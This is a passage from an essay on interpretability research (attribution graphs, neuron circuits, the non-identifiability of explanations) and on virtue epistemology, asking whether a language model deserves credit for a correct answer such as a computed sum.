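The graph for 36 + 59 also has parallel paths, but they calculate different parts of the answer. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they produce 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98, so only the last digit changed. Neither path is enough to produce 95 on its own, so they are better seen as parts of one mechanism than as competing mechanisms.

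The path for the last digits uses a memorized fact, that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in very different texts. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, the model has to predict the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. Replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The model has memorized a small table and uses it in a method that works for many sums it has probably never seen. By the definition used here, that method is a generalizing mechanism, even though one of its steps is recall.

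### How far the graphs can be trusted

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, so they don't show what to expect from a prompt chosen at random. Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely the transcoders and graphs match the original models.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs, 18-layer model | 11.5% |
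| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Rank correlation between one feature's predicted influence on another and the measured effect of removing it | 0.72 |
| Similarity in direction between the predicted and actual change, one layer after a disturbance (1 is identical) | About 0.8 |

The rank correlation, averaged over 20 prompts, is high enough to make the graph a good source of hypotheses, but not to justify relying on every connection in it. The match between predicted and actual changes also gets much worse over several layers. This matters most for long chains of steps, which are often the best evidence that a model worked something out.

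If the graph contains a direct connection from A to B and the experimenter keeps the attention patterns fixed, suppressing A is almost bound to weaken B, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. Changes further along, for example in C and then in the answer, are more informative. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

#### Errors, attention and silent features

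Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so a path cannot be traced back past one. In one representative graph, about 61 percent of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt, and the rest started in error terms. That remainder could include a route that the transcoder failed to capture. In an extreme case, a user scrambled the letters in a request for malware, and Haiku refused. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognized the request.

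Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to a particular word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this back to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions, which make up many benchmarks. In one about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter in front of 1945, but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. Without that step, readers can't tell from the graph whether the model recalled the date or followed a cue.

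Ameisen and colleagues suggested splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions. Researchers have since added these contributions to attribution graphs, which lets them trace some of these steps.

The graphs also include only active features, so they omit any backup mechanism that another mechanism has suppressed, as well as the suppression itself. Ameisen and colleagues met this problem when they studied why Haiku sometimes makes up facts. By default, "can't answer" features are active, and features for familiar names switch them off. To find the "can't answer" features, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. They suggest that researchers could also remove features one at a time and see which inactive ones become active.

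Each graph explains a single token, so a long written solution would need many graphs. Shen and colleagues reduce the number by tracing only a few tokens in each sentence, choosing ones where the model was uncertain and where a replacement changes what follows. They then compare the graphs with the written reasoning and use mismatches to detect reasoning that does not reflect the model's computation. The method did better than earlier detectors on four datasets, but it only scores the written reasoning and does not identify the mechanism that produced the answer.

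### Later versions and outside tests

Anthropic has released an open-source library for making attribution graphs and has worked with researchers at several organizations, including EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, to replicate and extend this work. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, lists attribution graphs among the interpretability methods Anthropic experimented with in assessing the model's alignment.

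Better transcoders have brought modest gains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers. On 100 prompts, this raised the share of influence that could be traced back to the prompt to 0.617, from 0.577 when the same total number of active features was chosen separately within each layer.

Transcoders may not be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's own MLP neurons can describe its computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, a related tool. They built a method for tracing circuits directly through the neurons, which avoids the risk that a transcoder works differently from the MLP it replaces. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons gave clearly worse graphs than transcoders, but they simply set weakly active neurons to zero, so the two results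 don't necessarily conflict.

#### How many neurons the answer needs

The company Goodfire used an attribution graph to find 18 neurons behind Qwen3-32B's answer "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When those neurons were removed, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons instead left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a group needs and whether other neurons would work equally well.

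Yavuz studied two-step questions in three smaller models, each with between one and two billion parameters. One question led from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the models prefer the intermediate result in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 combinations of the 12 neurons. For the question about Scar, replacing four neurons was enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

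In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neuron in common could each change the preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, compared with 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation. Either way, a group of neurons that changes an answer may be only one of several that can.

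Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that comparing against random neurons is not enough. Twelve neurons in a small Qwen model seemed important for questions about capitals, because setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 percent. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so although the model needed them, they carried no detectable information about which capital was correct. Swapping "Texas" for "California" is therefore a better test, because it changes the content of the intermediate result and not only its strength.

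### When several explanations fit the same network

A more general objection is that the tests researchers use may never single out one explanation. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

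They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit could be read as logic gates in 535.8 different ways. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count activations above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we raise the threshold to 1.5. Both readings can be consistent with the rest of the network.

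Méloux and colleagues also worked in the reverse direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for parts of the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They required that changing such a part always have the same effect as changing the corresponding step. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to about four gates. A language model is much larger and trained on far more tasks, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

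A match between an algorithm and a network can even be meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) allowed arbitrarily complicated translations between the two. An algorithm could then predict the effects of swapping internal states more than 80 percent of the time in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The translation produced the match, much as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself.

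#### Replies to the objection

One reply is that an explanation does not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues note that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended their method partly on these grounds in the dispute with Makelov, Lange and Nanda over dormant paths. This is a good reply for someone who wants to steer a model, but it does not help much with finding out how the model produced an answer, because two explanations can predict the same outputs while only one of them involves recall.

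Another reply is to set stricter requirements for an explanation. The obvious one, simplicity, did not single out one explanation in the XOR experiments, and it seems arbitrary to reject a circuit for having one more neuron than its rival. Méloux and colleagues are more hopeful about requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. *Position* (2026) asks researchers at least to state their assumptions, for example that their circuit includes every causal path, or that patching did not activate a dormant one.

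Different circuits may also be versions of the same mechanism, like the copying circuits that Makou and colleagues found in the Pythia models, where activations from rarer words could even replace those from more common ones. There can therefore be fewer mechanisms than circuits. This doesn't fully explain the XOR result, because some of the explanations there involved different algorithms.

The objection is weaker than it seems when applied to a single answer. Each of the 85 circuits could have computed XOR alone, but the network ran with all its parts, and the researchers know every activation in that run. They can still describe the run in different ways, but many of those descriptions give the same answer to what we want to know. For example, one of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph responds mainly to Texas law and government. Whether we label it "Texas" or "Texas law", the model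 still used the state as an intermediate step to reach the capital.

The direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" could be a stored association or a hidden step through Texas. A researcher could test this by replacing Texas with California wherever the original model represents the state, while leaving "Dallas" unchanged. A stored association would still raise the logit of "Austin", but a hidden step through Texas would no longer do so.

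## Deciding whether an answer is to the model's credit

Researchers may find that a model both recalled the answer to a sum and calculated it, and that either process alone would have produced the answer. They then know what happened in the network but still have to decide whether the model was right because it can add. Philosophers also ask whether a person's correct answer is due to ability, because someone who is right only by luck does not seem to know the answer.

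*Knowledge as Credit for True Belief* (Greco, 2004) gives an example that goes back to Bertrand Russell. Smith looks at a watch and correctly concludes that it is three o'clock, but the watch happened to stop exactly twelve hours earlier. Smith can read a watch, but that ability does not explain why the belief is true. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a true and well-justified belief can fall short of knowledge.

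Virtue epistemology evaluates beliefs by the abilities that produced them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, many virtue epistemologists hold that to know something is to believe the truth because of an intellectual ability, so that the belief is to the person's credit.

### Being right because of an ability

Sosa (2008), in *Knowing full well*, treats a belief as a performance that can succeed on three levels. It is accurate if it is true, adroit if it is competent, and apt if it is true because it is competent. A performance can be accurate and adroit without being apt. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Explanations* describes an archer who shoots skillfully and hits the target, but only because one wind blew the arrow off course and another blew it back.

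Sosa defines a competence as a disposition that is based in the performer and makes success very likely under normal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his scheme also covers performances nobody intends, such as a heartbeat, so it can apply to a language model whether or not the model has intentions. Fierro and colleagues give a virtue-based definition of knowledge for language models that is harder to apply. It requires that only truthfulness motivate the model's belief, and they say how to test for this is an open question.

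Sosa does not require that the performer would also have succeeded in slightly different circumstances. A shot can be apt even if a gust of wind nearly ruined it. So a model could deserve credit for an answer even if a small change in the prompt's wording would have made it answer incorrectly.

Greco starts from how people give credit. If the baseball player Ken Griffey Jr. makes a diving catch, he gets credit for it. If he trips and the ball bounces off his head into his glove, he has still caught it, but he gets no credit. Greco explains that a person gets credit for a success only if their ability is an important, necessary and salient part of its causes.

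What is salient depends on what is unusual and on what people want to know. Sparks explain a fire in most buildings, but not in a welding shop, where sparks fly all day. In the watch example, the coincidence is so unusual that it replaces Smith's ability as the explanation. Greco insists that salience depends on what is in fact normal and on the interests actually at stake, not merely on where people direct their attention.

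Turri (2011), in *Manifest Failure*, thinks that even this is not enough, because a success can be due to an ability without manifesting it. When a glass falls and breaks because it is fragile, the breaking manifests its fragility. If someone catches the glass because they know it is fragile, it stays whole because of its fragility but doesn't manifest it. For Turri, knowledge requires that being right manifest the person's competence.

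### Directions from a stranger

Lackey (2007) argues in *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know* that people know many things for which they deserve no credit. In one example, Morris arrives at the station in Chicago and asks the first adult he meets for directions to the Sears Tower. The stranger knows the city extremely well and correctly says that the tower is two blocks east. Morris believes the stranger and seems to know where the tower is. But the stranger's knowledge of Chicago best explains why Morris is right, and Morris contributed very little.

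Supporters of the credit view have several replies. Sosa gives Morris partial credit, like the credit a quarterback gets for a touchdown pass that also depends on the rest of the team. Greco argues that people can share credit for a success even if one of them did most of the work. Turri illustrates this with a hockey player who taps in the puck after a teammate's brilliant play and still deserves credit for the goal. Riggs (2009) doubts that Morris knows where the tower is. He also separates praise from attributability, and requires only that being right be attributable to the person.

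Lackey answered with a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. If credit requires a lot from the person, Morris gets none, and much of what people learn from others doesn't count as knowledge. If it requires little, people in Gettier cases get credit too, since they also use their abilities. Sharing credit does not by itself solve this, because we still need to know how large a contribution is enough.

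Greco eventually gave up the salience test, partly because of the objection from testimony and partly because of knowledge gained from instruments such as thermometers, as Bernecker (2023) recounts in *Greco's explanatory salience contextualism revisited*. No amount of salience seemed to fit both these cases and Gettier cases. Greco's newer account requires that an ability contribute in a way that would regularly meet people's need for information. Bernecker thinks Greco could have kept the original idea by replacing its causal notion of explanation with inference to the best explanation.

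### The one real barn

In another well-known example, Henry is driving through the country and correctly identifies a barn. He does not know that the local people have put up fake barns all over the area and that he is looking at the only real one. Duncan Pritchard argues that Henry's belief is true because of his good eyesight, so Sosa's account has to count it as knowledge, although Henry obviously does not know it is a barn.

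Some philosophers reply that Henry's success is not due to ability. Others say that he does know, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which most people without training in philosophy agreed. Greco holds that an ability is always relative to an environment. Henry can tell barns from cows and trees, which is enough in most places, but here he would have to tell real barns from fake ones. Bernecker describes a later refinement in which the relevant environment depends on the person's practical purposes. Someone sent to fetch a shovel from the barn on a farm with no fakes can know which building is the barn, even if there are fakes elsewhere in the area.

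### What the accounts ask of a model's answer

To apply Sosa's account, researchers first have to say which competence they mean. A stored answer to 36 + 59 is reliable for that sum, so it would count as a competence if the task were only that sum. The encyclopedia calls this the generality problem and notes that Linda Zagzebski prefers to define abilities broadly. For a model, the range of questions could be all sums of two four-digit numbers. Researchers should set the range before they look at the answer, because otherwise they can always find one narrow enough for the model to pass. They then need evidence that a mechanism works across that range and that it made this answer correct.

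Greco's original test also requires that nothing unusual explain the success better than the ability does. If a user has pasted the solution earlier in the prompt, the copy may explain the right answer even if the model can solve such problems. Under the newer account, researchers would have to show that the mechanism contributed in a way users could regularly rely on. Turri's account requires the right answer to manifest the ability, which depends on how the ability led to the answer.

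Lackey's objection also applies to language models, because they learn nearly all their facts from human text. When a model correctly says that Astrid Lindgren was born in Vimmerby, most of the credit belongs to her biographers. Virtue epistemologists such as Sosa and Greco count good memory as an ability, so the model might still get some credit for recalling the fact, but not for working it out.

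Training need not get the credit for every answer, even if it gets the credit for answers it stored in the model. A model that uses a method it learned in training resembles people who learned to add at school, who still get credit for their sums because they used the method they were taught. A stored answer is more like Lackey's case of innate knowledge, where evolution would have supplied the belief itself and so, rather than the person, best explains why it is true.

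The fake barns matter when a method works on most questions but not on most of those in a particular test. Suppose a model counts the days between two dates correctly except that it ignores leap days. It takes a test in which all but one of the intervals include February 29, and it answers that one correctly. The model used an ability that is fairly reliable for dates in general but not for the questions in this test. The fairest report would credit the model and state the range of questions to which the credit applies.

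### Five possible outcomes

Suppose a model has correctly answered a sum, and the competence being assessed is the ability to add. A thorough investigation could end in any of five ways. For each, the table shows whether the answer was correct through computation, as Sosa and Turri require, and whether computation was a necessary and salient cause, as Greco originally required.

| Outcome | Right through computation? | Necessary and salient cause? |
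|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | No | No |
| Computation alone | Yes, if the steps were sound | Yes |
| Both active, each sufficient | Yes, and through memory too | Not strictly necessary |
| One active, the other standing by | Only if computation did the work | Only if computation did the work |
| Memory built on the computation | Only if the computed value determined the answer | Necessary, but perhaps not salient |

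A model that recalls a sum from memory alone gets no credit for adding, no matter how often it gives the right answer and even if it learned the sum from a reliable source. Its success is evidence of good memory and reliable training text.

**Computation alone.** A correct answer that comes from computation alone normally earns full credit, but not when errors in the computation cancel out. Suppose a model computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by taking 4 + 17 to be 20 and 20 × 2 to be 42, then adds 7 and gets the correct answer, 49. Without the computation, the model would no longer get the right answer, and it used no memory, but it was right only because the two errors canceled out. Researchers therefore have to check the intermediate results as well as whether the answer depends on the computation.

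Greco's wording causes trouble when memory and computation were each enough to produce the answer, because neither was necessary. If credit required a necessary cause, neither ability would get any, even though the model was not lucky. That seems wrong, and a comparison with human reasoning supports a different verdict. Turri mentions a person who believes something on the basis of several independent lines of reasoning, each of which would have been enough. On Gilbert Harman's theory, which Turri is discussing, the person can know the conclusion as long as at least one line is sound.

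So a model's ability can deserve credit for an answer even when another mechanism also caused it. Here the model got the sum right by adding and also by recalling it. This differs from the quarterback's partial credit, because a pass needs someone to catch it, while neither mechanism here needed the other. It also avoids much of Lackey's dilemma. In a Gettier case, the ability explains why the person has the belief but not why it is true, whereas this computation reaches the correct sum by correct steps. However, crediting the ability to add doesn't imply that the model would have failed without it.

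If the model computed the answer and could have recalled it from memory but didn't, it gets full credit, just as a student who keeps the solutions in a closed bag hasn't cheated. The case is harder to judge when the model recalled the answer, and that recall suppressed a computation that would have given the same result.

Credit for a correct answer depends on what made that answer right, so a model gets no credit for a competence it did not use. Greco describes Charlie, who has excellent reasons to believe that he will catch his connection in Chicago. He ignores them and believes it out of wishful thinking, because he wants to see his fiancée. The belief is true and he could have reasoned his way to it, but he gets no credit for reasoning he did not do. If a model's unused competence would have produced the right answer anyway, the model's success was no accident, which is a good reason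 to trust the model but not to credit that competence.

A recalled answer would still be to the model's credit if the model's computation had been checking it. Similarly, an accountant who copies a total from an old report, but would have noticed a wrong one, is using the ability to add even when there is nothing to correct. Researchers can test for this by replacing the stored answer with a wrong one and seeing whether the computation corrects it. It did not in the addition network that Du and colleagues trained, where memorized wrong digits replaced correct ones.

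The same network raises the most difficult case, because its memory used parts of the general method. If a correct answer came from that memory, removing the method would also remove the answer, so losing the answer would not be enough to credit the method.

In an example from Turri, Watson competently examines a crime scene but wrongly concludes that the murderer has a limp. Sherlock Holmes is so pleased with Watson's careful work that he kicks the murderer hard enough to give him one. Watson's belief is now true because he was competent, but it is not knowledge. Turri also compares two microwave ovens. One boils a cup of water with microwaves. In the other, the microwaves set fire to a wire, and the fire boils the water. The boiling depends on the oven's power in both cases, but only the first oven boils the water.

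A computation could serve only as a cue that helps the model find a stored answer. Suppose the model has memorized that 3012 + 2473 = 5485, and it also computes the first digit, 5. Researchers could replace the signal for that computed 5 with the signal for a 6. If the model then outputs 6 as the first digit, the computed value determines the digit and the model deserves credit. If it outputs neither 5 nor 6, the computation was probably a cue. If it still outputs 5, memory may have been enough without the computed digit, or the model may have a second copy of that digit.

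### Combining evidence about one answer

Researchers rarely know for certain which outcome they have. They can combine several uncertain tests with the same rule as for a single probe reading, multiplying the odds that the model computed the answer by each result's likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely the result is if the model computed the answer than if it did not.

Suppose the odds that the model computed the answer are even at first, and a patching test gives a result that is four times as likely if the model computed the answer as if it did not. The odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. If a second, independent test gives a result that is three times as likely if the model computed the answer, the odds rise to 12 to 1, or about 92 percent.

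If both tests use the same contrast prompt, the second adds less evidence, because a flaw in that prompt could mislead both. For example, the second result might occur in 90 percent of cases where the model computed the answer, and normally in 30 percent of cases where it did not. But when the first test has misled the researchers, the contrast prompt is often at fault, so the second result occurs in 60 percent of those cases. The ratio is then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 instead of 3, and the odds rise only to 6 to 1, or about 86 percent. If the second test could only repeat the first one's error, the probability would stay at 80 percent.

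The starting odds matter as much as the tests. The model has very likely stored the answer to a sum like 2 + 2, so it might be reasonable to start with odds of 1 to 9 that it computed the answer. The same two independent tests, which together multiply the odds by 12, would raise them to 12 to 9, or 57 percent. For the sum of two random six-digit numbers, one might start at 9 to 1 and end at 108 to 1, or 99 percent.

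Researchers could estimate these ratios on small networks trained to copy or recall on cue, but a test may be less reliable in a large model. A ratio also compares only two possibilities, but there are five outcomes. A result that favors computation alone over memory alone may be just as likely when both were active as when only computation was. In that case, it can't show whether memory also contributed.

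Suppose researchers have tested 100 answers and put the chance that the model computed each one at 80 percent. They should expect the model to have computed about 80 of them, though they can't tell which ones. If the errors are independent, the true number will usually lie between 72 and 88. But if all 100 tests depend on the same doubtful assumption, such as that a feature is labeled correctly, and that assumption is wrong, the model could have computed far fewer than 80.

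Even a very high probability may not settle a single case. Greco discusses one reason, known as the lottery problem. A person with one ticket in a lottery with odds of ten million to one has excellent grounds for believing that it will lose, yet does not seem to know this before the draw. Someone who reads the result in a newspaper does seem to know that it lost, even though newspapers make mistakes.

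How often a model computes its answers doesn't show whether it computed a particular one, because the frequency would be the same if the model had recalled that answer. Patching the run that produced the answer gives evidence about that answer specifically. If the patch is only 80 percent reliable, it will often be wrong, but further tests of the same kind can strengthen the evidence, whereas better statistics about other answers cannot.

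### Whether a single answer can earn credit

There is a good case that researchers can establish whether a model deserves credit for an individual answer, because they can record every activation in a run, repeat the run exactly, and intervene as often as they like. Beckmann and Queloz point out that nobody has this kind of access to humans or other animals. A teacher checking whether a pupil worked out an answer can look at the written steps and ask questions, but cannot return the pupil to the same state and remove one memory. People still routinely give each other credit on much weaker evidence than researchers can get from a model.

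The best reply is that access to a model's internals does not by itself explain its answer. A complete record of a run includes every neuron's contribution, but researchers still have to work out which neurons together make up an ability to add. Repeating the run exactly adds no new evidence. Interventions do, but they produce altered runs, and researchers have to argue from these to the original. That argument is sometimes strong, as when replacing an intermediate result changes the answer to exactly the value the proposed computation would give. These advantages are real, but they help most with tasks whose steps researchers already understand.

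The case against rests on four difficulties.

The first difficulty is entanglement. If memory and computation share neurons, researchers may be unable to remove one without damaging the other. They can still ask which one produced the answer, just as we can ask whether a pianist was playing from memory or sight-reading, though both use the same fingers. To find out, they can change an intermediate value instead of removing parts. This works for arithmetic and for chains of facts, but much less well for judgments about an argument or a line of prose, because nobody knows what the intermediate values should be.

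Redundancy is less of a problem for deciding credit than for explaining an answer completely. Researchers can never be sure they have found every backup. But if they have shown that a sound computation was active and sufficient, an undiscovered backup that was inactive would not matter, and an undiscovered memorized answer that was also active would only mean that the model reached the right answer in two ways. However, researchers who find a memorized answer and stop looking may deny credit to a computation that was also active.

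The dependence on the chosen contrast looks more serious, since researchers can trace the same answer to different parts of the network by using different contrast prompts. Greco's account offers a reply, because explanations of why people succeed vary in the same way. Police officers and politicians cite different causes of a falling crime rate, and all of those causes may be real. Similarly, "Why did the model answer 95 and not 94?" and "Why did it answer with a number?" are different questions. To judge the ability to add, researchers should choose in advance contrasts that change only the sum. If several reasonable contrasts of this kind still lead to different verdicts, researchers should withhold credit until they know why.

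Finally, several explanations may fit the same network. This matters only if they disagree about whether the answer came from an ability, and many do not. But even researchers who agree on every activation and every intervention could disagree about whether a stored correction to a computed digit is part of the model's ability to add. Turri gives no general theory of when an outcome manifests a disposition, and relies on people being very good at telling. People have a lifetime of experience with things like glasses and ovens to draw on, but no experience with the inside of a transformer. More experiments would not settle the researchers' disagreement. They would have to say what they mean by the ability, and then a test like replacing the computed digit could give a clear answer in some cases.

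### Crediting the ability across many answers

Another proposal is to credit the model with an ability based on many answers, rather than give it credit for single ones. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) recommends testing for competence by combining carefully controlled behavioral tests with interventions on the model's internals. Across many answers, the peculiarities of individual prompts tend to average out, and researchers can test the ability on questions the model cannot have seen.

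Greco's examples give this proposal some support. People credit Griffey's skill for a spectacular catch partly because he makes such catches all the time, while the same catch by a poor fielder looks more like luck. Greco's newer account also refers to what an ability would regularly do, which is easier to establish from many answers than from one.

The proposal doesn't settle whether a particular answer is to the model's credit, because it assesses the model's general ability. According to Riggs, credit theories concern whether being right "in this instance" is attributable to the person. Griffey is just as good a player on the day he makes a catch because the ball bounces off his head, but his record does not earn him credit for that catch. Similarly, a model's proven ability to add does not earn it credit for a sum it recalled. The proposal can still serve someone comparing two models,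 but not someone citing one surprising answer as evidence of reasoning, because that claim is about the one answer.

Dividing the answers into narrower groups recovers some of the lost information about individual answers. Suppose that of the 100 sums, 50 involve long numbers and 50 involve short ones, and that the model computed 49 of the long sums and 31 of the short ones. The overall share is still 80 percent, but the share is 98 percent for long sums and 62 percent for short ones. Researchers could reasonably presume that the model computed the answer to a long sum unless a test on the particular run suggests otherwise. They would have to examine each short sum separately, because the group's share is weak evidence about any one answer.
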